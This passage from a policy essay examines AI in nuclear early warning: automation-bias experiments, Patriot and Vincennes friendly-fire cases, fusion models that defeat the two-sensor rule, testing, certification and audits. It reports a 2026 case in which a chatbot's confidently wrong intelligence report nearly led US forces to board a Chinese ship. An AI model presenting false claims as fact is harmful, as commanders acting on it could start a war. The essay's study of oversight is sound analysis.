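The second row understates the problem because it includes rounds in which the algorithm was right, about half the total, when cadets had no wrong advice to follow. The third row counts only the rounds with wrong advice, so it is more relevant to a false alarm. Cadets accepted wrong recommendations about one time in twelve.

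The apparent algorithm aversion in the last row may come mostly from how the rounds were counted. The cadets played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of their rounds, which comes to roughly 520 rounds with advice. The published count covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. Many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had probably just kept a correct answer.

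Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but a person's AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. AI tools also became much more common in the three years between the public's test in 2022 and the cadets' test.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when it had not. Trusting tested equipment more is normally a good habit, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. A warning crew would be in a similar position if its software had passed every test and still had a hidden fault.

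The cadets resemble warning officers more than the general public does, but they worked alone, and their only reward was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks. Members of a real crew can telephone the sensor sites and argue with each other, which should help them catch errors.

Other differences suggest that the experiment understates the danger. Warning software would be right far more often than half the time, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. The cadets also chose an answer before they received the advice, whereas a warning crew usually sees the computer's report first. The researchers could not test whether people notice what a machine fails to report, which a crew would have to do to catch a missed attack.

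### The Patriot in Iraq

The best evidence from combat comes from the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this happened. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led the human-factors study after the deaths.

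The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit, but the Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft.

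Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use that mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too quickly for a person to control each step of the defence. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army emerged from the war confident in automatic mode and then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

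In 2003 a Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed a unit to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The Tornado's identification signal should have prevented this, but the identification system was faulty. The Army had taught its crews to trust the Patriot without question, and Hawley thinks this crew did so.

Commanders then added a human check by keeping the Patriots in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the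 F-18 instead.

The officer had the authority to prevent the shot, but he did not know or had forgotten what the system would do when he gave that order. An Army board later recommended reprimanding him for failing to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight.

### What the tests had already shown

Both deadly weaknesses had appeared before the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's identification system had performed badly in many training exercises. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* quotes the board as calling the failure "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Hawley adds that operational tests between the two wars had produced some of the same kinds of incident. He had described the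 dangers of relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him it had "predicted everything that happened".

The case is evidence against Horowitz's argument that militaries will reject unsafe systems. The tests exposed the problems, but the Army used the system in war without fixing them. The alternative was to leave troops with less protection against ballistic missiles. Officials selecting warning software could face a similar choice if they thought the old system would miss an attack.

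According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have a larger role in choosing targets. It also found that the Patriot could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors, which might have shown the crews that the aircraft were friendly.

Hawley also wants better human control, but he doubts that putting a person in charge of an automatic system achieves it. People are bad at spending hours watching for a rare failure. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators also lose skills they do not use. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that twelve years of training mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything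 else in the air.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if it meets a legal requirement for human control. After 2003 the Army added oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to check the Patriot's classifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events did not go as planned.

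A Patriot crew is more like a warning crew than a cadet looking at pictures is, because it works with live radar and can receive a false missile track. But warning officers have minutes to decide, while Patriot operators may have seconds, and warning officers do not fire a weapon when they make a mistake. They also see too many false tracks to believe that their computers are infallible. Warning crews will become more like Patriot crews if new software removes most of those false tracks.

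### When people overrule correct data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The Navy's investigation found, more narrowly, that Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but that crew members reported it descending towards them and took it for an Iranian fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew expected an air attack.

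Software that raised an alarm when the crew's reports contradicted its own data might have saved the airliner. This is a good argument for giving machines a larger role in warning, since officers who expect an attack can see one in harmless data. But the system's design contributed to the crew's mistake, because operators had to read the altitude as a number and work out for themselves whether it was rising. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents. He describes a similar pattern after the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

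### A false report about a Chinese ship

A more recent case involved intelligence analysis rather than early warning. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and planned to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

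The error came from an analyst at Special Operations Command who had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the contents look more reliable than they were.

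Armed troops were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked into the report only just before the operation and discovered how the analyst had produced it, according to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of CNN's four unnamed sources said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and boarding a ship would not necessarily have led to fighting. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions.

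Human oversight arguably worked in this case, because someone asked what the report was based on and found that the central claim was false, and nobody boarded the ship. But several people had passed the report on, and commanders had sent up aircraft, before anyone examined the evidence. Each person who acted on the report may also have made it look more credible to the next.

The delay matters more when there is less time. A cargo ship is slow, and officials could call off the boarding at the last moment without losing much. If a warning centre took as long to trace a claim to its source, the missiles would land before it finished.

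If NORAD still counts strategic intelligence as one of the two sources it needs, as Blair said it did in the Cold War, a false AI-assisted report about Russian or Chinese preparations could also supply that source. A single mistaken sensor would then give the commander the second.

### What a shared error does to the two-sensor rule

The two-sensor rule is meant to make this kind of coincidence extremely unlikely. Suppose a satellite and a radar each mistake a harmless event for an attack once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same event once in a million cases (1,000 × 1,000).

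Now suppose that some errors have a common cause that misleads both. If p is each sensor's error rate and β is the share of its errors that come from the common cause, then

P(both wrong) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 5 per cent, the first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. The second term is about one in a million and hardly matters. The last column of the table applies these rates to 78 doubtful events a year, the number of possible threats to North America detected in 1979.

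| Errors with a common cause | Both sensors wrong | How often, at 78 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in about 13,000 years |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | Once in about 1,200 years |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | Once in about 250 years |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | Once in about 64 years |

The error rates are invented, but with any small rates, a few shared errors will soon make both sensors wrong more often than coincidence does. Better sensors may not help much either. If engineers cut each sensor's errors tenfold by removing only independent ones, the two will still be wrong together about once in 20,000 cases.

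A commander who overlooks the common cause will also be far too confident that an attack is real. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance that any given one of 78 doubtful events is real is roughly one in a million. Suppose both sensors report an attack and neither ever misses a real one. The chance that the attack is real then rises to about 50 per cent if the sensors' errors are independent, but to only about 2 per cent if 5 per cent of the errors are shared.

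Some natural events, such as the aurora, can mislead both sensors by registering on infrared and returning radar echoes. A harmless rocket is a more serious problem because both sensors can detect it correctly. The two-sensor rule gave little protection against mistaking the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 for an attack, since a second sensor could have confirmed the launch but not its purpose.

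A second source can also fail without anyone noticing. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that in December 2024 the cruiser shot down an American fighter that its crew had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. A data link that shares information between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the friend-or-foe system were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Aircraft that should have appeared as friendly were labelled unknown. A warning crew could likewise misinterpret a lack of radar detections if it did not know whether the radar was working.

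### How a fusion model can become the common cause

Putting one model in charge of both sensors can create shared errors even if the satellite and the radar fail independently. One cause is cueing. When the satellite reports a launch, it makes sense for the software to search the radar data along the missile's predicted path and accept weaker echoes there than usual. But if the satellite is wrong, the lower threshold makes the radar more likely to confirm the mistake. Suppose each sensor normally errs once in 1,000 cases, but the lower threshold makes the radar err once in 50. Both sensors will then be wrong together once in 50,000 cases, 20 times as often as if the software had read them separately.

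Rule-based fusion can have this fault too, but an engineer could find the lower threshold in the code, whereas in a learned model the fault may be spread over millions of parameters. If nearly all the attacks in the training data include both a bright plume and a clear radar track, the model may learn to treat one as a sign of the other. It could then give a high score to an event that only the satellite detected. A mislabelled training example or a bad update could also change how the model processes data from both sensors at once.

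An officer who counts such a score as the agreement of two sensors is really relying on a single piece of software.

A fused score cannot independently confirm the data that went into it. Fusion can still be useful, and a model could even learn to recognise the aurora as a common cause.

### Keeping the sensors apart

Designers can preserve the two-sensor rule by giving each sensor its own model. Each model would use only its own sensor's data, and the crew would treat an attack as confirmed only if both models detected it. This separation adds little protection unless the models also have separate training data, developers and computers. Even then, they may make some of the same mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

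Keeping the models separate reduces accuracy somewhat. If each model detects 95 per cent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, both will detect only about 90 per cent (0.95²). A fusion model could recover some of the rest by combining two faint signals that fit together. A sensible compromise is to let the fusion model raise an alert, so that people start checking early, but to require the separate models to agree before anyone expresses high confidence in an attack.

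That compromise would prevent cueing errors from counting as confirmation. The crew would still need launch notices and knowledge of what the other country is doing to recognize a real but harmless rocket.

### Giving the crew something to check

Showing the raw data beside the software's conclusion lets a crew notice when the two don't match, much as the erratic numbers revealed the false alarm of June 1980. But the Vincennes crew could see the correct altitude and still got it wrong. The display has to make the important comparison easy, for example by showing which sensors have detected the object, which have not, and which are not working.

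Explaining the model's reasoning may be of limited help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs that make people verify an output independently protect best. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

One officer could judge the sensor data before seeing the model's output, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. This would take perhaps half a minute and give the commander a second opinion that the model had not influenced, although the officer would still depend on the same sensors. Nobody appears to have published a test of this arrangement with warning crews, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

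### Practising with errors

A crew that never sees its software fail has little chance to learn to recognise its errors. Hawley recommends training on "tough cases" and criticises the Army for having judged its Patriot crews on rote drills. Instructors could plant convincing errors in a warning crew's simulated exercises, such as a fused score that rests on only one sensor or a research rocket that the software labels as a missile.

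Instructors should plant errors only in the simulator. Planting them in the live system would test crews more realistically, but simulated data on live screens caused the false alarm of November 1979. Instructors also need to include scenarios in which a doubtful-looking attack is real, and to count both the real attacks that crews dismiss and the false ones they accept. If every surprising report in training turns out to be false, crews will learn to dismiss surprising reports, including those of a real nuclear attack.

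Even better exercises would leave gaps in operators' training. Hawley points out that extreme situations, when skilled operators are needed most, are the hardest to simulate. He also found that the Army moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. A military that wants experts to supervise its warning software has to keep them in the job for years, which may be harder than buying the software.

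### Time and permission to doubt

A well-trained officer also needs to be able to act on a doubt. Petrov could do so in 1983 because his computer's warning went through him. If software sends its warning to every command post at once, the crew has to try to withdraw a report that others are already acting on. The Patriot's two modes differ in a similar way. In one, the operator has to approve an engagement, and in the automatic mode he has to intervene to stop it. Under the Pentagon's 2026 request for threat-detection software, some alerts would go straight into automated workflows, which is closer to the automatic mode.

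Requiring an officer's approval protects against false alarms but could delay a real warning if the officer hesitates. Designers could reduce this risk by having the system send the alert to other centres immediately, marked as unconfirmed, and by barring any change in nuclear readiness until a person had checked it. Crews would also have to trust that an honest mistake, whether approving a false alarm or rejecting a real warning, would not end their careers.

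Caution can weaken a defence, as the Patriot's later history shows. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, so Hawley thinks the decision in effect made the Patriot unusable. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. In a state that launches nuclear weapons on warning, any extra minutes the warning crew takes leave the president less time to decide.

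## Do testing standards hold when forces are in a hurry?

Testing a system thoroughly and training its crews well takes years, and a government that fears a surprise attack may not want to wait. Two early warning systems went on duty amid such fears. The American radar at Thule, in Greenland, started work in 1960 and produced a famous false alarm within about five weeks. The Soviet satellites known as Oko ("eye") entered full service in 1982 and produced another famous false alarm within two years.

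### A radar with no time for a trial

American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, planners wanted the Thule radar finished in 1959, a second site in Alaska in 1960 and a third in Britain in 1961. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful of intercontinental missiles in 1960.

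The Thule radar station was behind schedule. Its detection radars reached "initial operational capability" in September 1960, according to a NORAD chronology. At that stage, crews start using equipment that engineers may still be completing. Radar echoes from the moon set off the false alarm on 5 October, when the radars had been on duty for between five days and five weeks.

These records do not show that anyone knew about the moon problem and fielded the radar anyway. But the moon returns every month, so running the radar for a few months without connecting it to the command posts would very probably have exposed the fault. Such a trial would also have meant a few more months without radar warning of a missile attack, which would have seemed reckless to anyone who believed in the 100 missiles.

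In a historical summary for early 1964, when the British site had just become fully operational, NORAD wrote that it still wanted improvements to make the network a "high-credence, high-confidence system". One was to detect missiles re-entering the atmosphere at less than 15 degrees, which the network might miss.

Using an incomplete radar can be sensible if its users know how far to trust it. But if Wright's account is correct, the system put the certainty of an attack at 99.9 per cent in October 1960. That figure was far higher than the confidence its owners had in the system more than three years later.

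### Satellites that could not see the missiles

The Soviet military declared its warning satellites fit for service before they could do their main job. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, reconstructed their history from Russian memoirs and American tracking of their orbits. He found large gaps between the official service dates and what the satellites could do at the time.

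| Date | Official step | What the satellites could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Limited service | No more than two worked at once, and none could watch operational American missile bases |
| Early 1981 | None | Controllers moved the satellites to where they could see the bases |
| 1982 | Full service | Seven satellites watched the bases continuously |
| 1996 | Service for the first part of a second-generation system | Two satellites could detect submarine missiles in the Atlantic, but one failed that November |

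Before 1981 the satellites were probably watching American test launches from California. Podvig suggests that only the ground control centre began work in 1978. If so, the early declaration did little direct harm, because the satellites could not see the missile bases and so could not raise false alarms about them. But the declaration shows that "accepted for service" could mean much less than an outsider would assume.

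The faults were well known by then. Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites exploded before engineers removed the charges in 1983. Software problems continued after the system entered full service. Podvig attributes the 1983 false alarm to software that could not cope with reflected sunlight.

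The designers knew that sunlight could cause trouble, so they had several satellites watch the same area to make it less likely that direct sun or reflections off clouds would blind them all at once. But they apparently did not protect the system against mistaking sunlight for a launch.

According to an account on armscontrol.ru, Petrov, the duty officer that night, came to believe that investigators blamed him because they did not want to admit that the equipment "had been rushed into service and had flaws". He had a personal interest in this explanation, but the record of malfunctions supports his claim that the equipment had flaws.

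The first half is less certain. Ten years passed between the draft design and full service, and the satellites had been in position to see the missile bases for more than two years before the alarm. The alarm is usually blamed on an alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that occurs around the equinoxes. The system had been through at least four equinoxes without any publicly known false alarm, so a year's trial might have missed the fault. More time would have helped less than at Thule, unless engineers had used it to look for this particular problem.

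The Soviet military had also set a modest requirement. Podvig argues that, in practice, the system had to detect a massive attack that could prevent retaliation, but not to detect isolated launches or cover every launch area. A low requirement makes it easier to approve a poor system. This one also gave Soviet officers a reason to doubt a report of five missiles, since the system was meant to detect a far larger attack.

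### Do new systems raise more than their share?

Two early alarms suggest a pattern but could be a coincidence. Suppose each warning system serves for 20 years and has one famous false alarm, equally likely to come at any time. The chance that it comes in the first five weeks is about 1 in 200, and the chance that it comes in the first two years is 1 in 10. For two particular systems, the chance that the first has its alarm within five weeks and the second within two years would be about 1 in 2,000.

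That overstates the evidence, because Thule and Oko come from a list of five famous alarms. Any of the five could have fallen in the first five weeks, and any of the other four in the first two years. Those 20 combinations raise the chance to about 1 in 100. Choosing the time limits after seeing the dates weakens the result further. The pattern is still suggestive, and it fits Littlewood and Strigini's report that software faults that cause frequent failures show up early.

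Old equipment also causes false alarms. By Podvig's dates, the Russian radars facing Norway had been on duty for at least ten years when the research rocket flew in 1995, and the alarms of June 1980 came from a failing chip. But the November 1979 alarm arose while engineers were testing software on a live system, so changes to a system may matter as much as its age. Comparing false alarms by the age of the equipment and the date of its last modification would settle the question, but no government has published those figures.

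If changes to a system are dangerous, frequent software updates are a concern even when the system is mature. NORAD's June 1980 repair software missed the error it was meant to catch.

### Less testing, for a reason

The American office that oversees operational testing faces other pressures besides the proposed budget cut. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts there in May 2025. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the department told officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than fielding AI that does not fully match its users' intentions.

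Neither policy is specifically about nuclear warning. The test office does not certify systems for nuclear command and control, and the officials who do may be as strict as ever. The cuts matter more for conventional software and sensors, which a smaller office will have less capacity to examine. Some of their output can reach a nuclear warning centre.

The United States has a serious reason to hurry. Its current infrared satellites are few, large and expensive, and General Hyten called them "big, fat, juicy targets" when he led Strategic Command. China and Russia have been developing weapons that could disable them. The longer their replacements spend in testing, the longer the country depends on satellites that an enemy might destroy at the start of a war, so delay also risks a missed attack.

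Hays says the Pentagon responded with many small satellites, commercial partnerships and rapid purchasing. Frank Calvelli, formerly the Air Force's chief buyer of space systems, promoted this approach, but he also wanted ground systems ready no later than the satellites they serve. This requirement is useful because otherwise a satellite can reach orbit before the software meant to interpret its data is finished, and its users will want to work with the data anyway.

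### How uncertified data gets into a certified system

Certification is supposed to show that a system will work exactly as intended, even during an attack, and will introduce no error or ambiguity into nuclear command. The older infrared satellites are certified. According to Hays, the Pentagon is now deploying satellite networks, which may contribute to nuclear warning, faster than officials can work out how to certify them.

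The difficulty is partly that the process was designed for small, closed systems. Officials could examine a few satellites, their ground station and the links between them from end to end. In a large constellation, operators replace satellites every few years, engineers revise the software, and data may travel through networks that also serve other users. The system might therefore change before officials had finished approving it.

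A rule that only certified systems may confirm an attack would not stop uncertified systems from influencing the warning. If an uncertified satellite cues a certified radar, the officer sees only the radar's detection, with no sign that the satellite prompted it.

Sensors built for missile defence can also pass false tracks to nuclear warning centres. Hays lists the radars of American missile-defence batteries and warships among those that already contribute to missile warning. Missile-defence crews can accept more false tracks than warning crews can. When one reaches a nuclear warning centre, the officer there may not know that it came from a sensor that engineers tuned for speed.

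Commercial technology adds another difficulty. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington. They note that governments had fewer than 500 satellites in orbit in the 1990s, while SpaceX alone has more than 8,000 today. A government can demand to see every part of equipment it builds itself, but the supplier of a commercial service may treat its software as a trade secret, and the supplier's other customers may want changes that have nothing to do with nuclear warning.

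Hays asks how commanders should weigh the lower-quality data from these new networks. The arithmetic shows why they need an answer before a crisis. Suppose that a certified satellite has reported a launch and that, given everything else known, the odds of a real attack are 1 to 100. A new constellation then reports the same launch. Its report multiplies the odds by

(chance that it reports a real attack) ÷ (chance that it reports a harmless event as an attack)

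If the constellation reports 95 per cent of real attacks and one harmless event in 1,000, a report raises the odds of a real attack 950-fold, and the chance of one becomes about 90 per cent. If it actually reports one harmless event in 20, the odds rise only 19-fold, and the chance is about 16 per cent. These rates are invented, but an officer would see the same report in both cases and would need good testing to know which rate to believe.

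The calculation also assumes that the two sources make unrelated mistakes. But the new warning satellites use infrared sensors, as the old ones do, so their agreement does not satisfy the two-sensor rule.

Commanders could exclude uncertified data, but they would lose useful warning, especially in the south, where radar coverage has a gap. As with fusion models, a better rule would let uncertified data start a check but not raise the official level of confidence. The software would have to label the origin of every track, including whether an uncertified cue led to it. Even then, an officer who has seen an alarming report cannot entirely disregard it while judging the rest of the evidence.

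### The argument from a race

Some analysts fear that competition will lower standards even if every government would prefer to keep them high. Hays thinks the incentives to deploy AI quickly probably outweigh those for safety and restraint in both the United States and China. The reasoning is that of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

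The invented scores in this table show how good each outcome is for one state. The rival faces the same choice, with the same scores.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| State tests fully | 3 | 1 |
| State fields early | 4 | 2 |

Fielding early earns a state one more point whatever its rival does, so both states field early and score 2. Both would have scored 3 if they had tested fully. A promise to test would not help much unless each state could check that the other was keeping it, and neither wants to show a rival its warning software.

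The main objection is that an unreliable warning system harms its owner first. Its false alarms wear out crews and frighten leaders, and they could lead to a war that destroys the country. Let c be the size of this harm to a state that fields its system early. The scores in the bottom row become 4 − c and 2 − c, so if c is greater than 1, testing fully is better whatever the rival does. There is then no dilemma, and a well-informed government would keep its standards without any agreement.

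The dispute is therefore about whether the harm to the owner outweighs the advantage of being first, and whether leaders know it. They will quickly notice a fault that fills screens with false tracks every night. But a fault that appears only in a crisis does no harm before then, so they may act as if c were close to zero. If two governments misjudge the risk by different amounts, the more optimistic one is likely to field its system first and put pressure on the other.

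Being first may matter less in early warning than in most military technology, because a rival's better warning is mainly a problem for a state that hopes to strike by surprise. If China's warning improves, American missiles become no easier to destroy. The pressure to hurry comes more from a rival's missiles that arrive on unexpected paths, its anti-satellite weapons, and its software for finding mobile launchers. Slowing the race to build these might do more for the quality of warning systems than a promise about warning software.

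### What would settle it

Russia after the Cold War provides some evidence for the more reassuring view. For much of 1999, its satellites could not see American missile bases for almost five hours a day, and in May 2001 a fire at the control station cut contact with all four satellites then in orbit. A frightened military in that situation might have used whatever systems were available or reacted to every ambiguous signal.

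Podvig judged in 2002 that the danger was much smaller than it looked. Russian officers knew how poor the system was, he argued, and must have reduced its role in any decision to launch. He put the probability that its failings would cause an irreversible mistake at virtually nil. He was reasoning about what a sensible military would do, without documents showing that Russia had changed its procedures. Still, the second-generation satellites spent more than a decade in an essentially experimental state, which does not look like a reckless rush to replace the old ones. (He also doubted that Russia would ever rebuild the network, but it has since added new radars and satellites.)

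His reasoning depends on officers knowing that their system is bad. Russian officers could see that their satellites were missing, but software with a hidden fault might look excellent, giving its users no reason to rely on it less.

By contrast, the Army took the Patriot to war with faults that its own exercises had shown. But the Army was worried about incoming missiles rather than a competitor's technology, so the case shows that urgency can override test results without showing that a race causes this. The Soviet declaration of 1978 is also ambiguous. It may have reflected competition with the United States, whose warning satellites were already working, or officials may just have wanted to report a project as finished.

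Better evidence would come from decisions about systems that failed a test. The race argument would gain support if governments granted more waivers after a rival announced progress, shortened trials that were finding faults, or dropped limits on false alarms from their requirements. It would lose support if commanders kept sending software back for repair even when they believed a rival was ahead, or restricted a new system to a minor role until it had a track record. Nuclear states keep nearly all such decisions secret, but investigators with clearance could compare them without publishing the details.

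### Reviews of the whole system

A fail-safe review is one way to give investigators that access. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how to keep nuclear systems safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. She wants every nuclear state to conduct one that considers AI. She argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but that these assumptions may no longer hold.

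The United States has adopted the basic idea. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led such a review in the early 1990s. The Pentagon said in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it had commissioned another such study, as Congress had directed, to cover warning systems as well as weapons. The government has published little about that study. Committing to have independent experts examine AI at regular intervals would go further than either effort.

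A fail-safe review is useful because it is broad. Its members can follow a track from an uncertified satellite through a missile-defence tool to a warning officer, even if a different office is responsible for each step. They could also ask whether commanders ignored an earlier test result. But if they meet every five years and engineers update the software monthly, about 60 versions will go into service between reviews.

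Williams adds that people who build advanced AI rarely understand nuclear operations, and many who run nuclear forces do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise, but there may be few candidates with the necessary clearance and no stake in the result.

Shaw and colleagues propose a broader body, a national commission on innovation in nuclear security, which Congress would set up. They also want nuclear modernisation to emphasise innovation over replacing Cold War equipment with newer versions. Their interviewees saw greater confidence in warning as one of the main opportunities. The commission could help the armed forces find good technology, but rejecting unsafe systems would be better left to a different body, because the commission would be promoting change as well as examining it.

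### A common test for risk

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a standard method for assessing any AI system used in nuclear command or warhead maintenance. Five bodies, including Strategic Command and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads, would write the method. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it.

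Assessors would test how often a model presents false information with confidence, using data like what it will receive in service. They would watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack it to see how the software and the crew responded. The operator test is especially valuable for early warning, because the published experiments on automation bias put far less strain on people than a nuclear alarm would.

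The proposal needs adapting for warning software. It focuses on invented information, a problem with chatbots and other generative AI, whereas a detector is more likely to mislabel a real signal. The memo sets no maximum false alarm rate and does not specify what result would keep a system out of service. Strategic Command would also help write and apply the method, then use the systems that passed. It knows the job best, but an independent assessor should have the power to object.

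The framework is a fellow's policy proposal, not a government programme. The memo also recommends giving AI specialists a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior officials that coordinates American nuclear programmes. The council can create subcommittees without a new law, so a limited version of this would be easy to try.

### Audits and updates

Independent auditors would look for what a programme's own managers have missed or would rather not report. Hays recommends mock attacks, severe stress tests and continuous verification, and names secrecy between departments and proprietary software as the main obstacles. The United States already has some independent oversight through its test office and GAO. GAO did not criticise NORAD's tests on the live system until after the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but its auditors could have identified the danger earlier if someone had sent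 them to look.

American nuclear reform has often followed a public failure. Hays describes how serious mistakes in handling nuclear weapons in the late 2000s led to an outside inquiry and, in 2009, to a new Air Force command responsible for bombers and land-based missiles. An audit before deployment matters more for a warning system, because its first serious failure might not leave time for an inquiry. To be effective, the auditors would need a purchase contract that gave them the right to inspect the supplier's software. They would also need to report to someone who did not depend on the programme's success.

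If a system must be retested after each update, frequent updates leave little time to test each version in live operation. By the rule of three, a month without a serious false alarm shows only that a system raises fewer than three a month, or 36 a year. If engineers change the software every month and count only experience with the current version, they can never use live operation to show a lower rate.

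Forces can carry over some test evidence from one version to the next. The detector's record still applies if an engineer changes the colour of a display, but much of it no longer applies if a developer retrains the detector. The retrained version should go through the stored data, the simulated attacks and a period of silent running. The office that certified the system, rather than the contractor, should decide which kind of change it is. Forces could also update nuclear warning systems only once or twice a year, after missile-defence crews had used the new version for some months.

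A slow update schedule is also risky, because the old version may have a security hole or may not recognise a missile that a rival has just deployed. Commanders would need an emergency procedure for urgent repairs, but in a hurry they would be tempted to use it for other updates too. One safeguard would be to make each emergency update expire after a fixed period unless it had passed the full set of tests.

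The central record of AI failures proposed in the Senate committee's draft bill would support this kind of monitoring. Strategic Command may already require retesting after every change to certified warning software, but the rules are secret. If they applied only to certified parts, a supplier could change how an uncertified sensor reports its tracks without triggering a retest, because the certifying office does not control that sensor.
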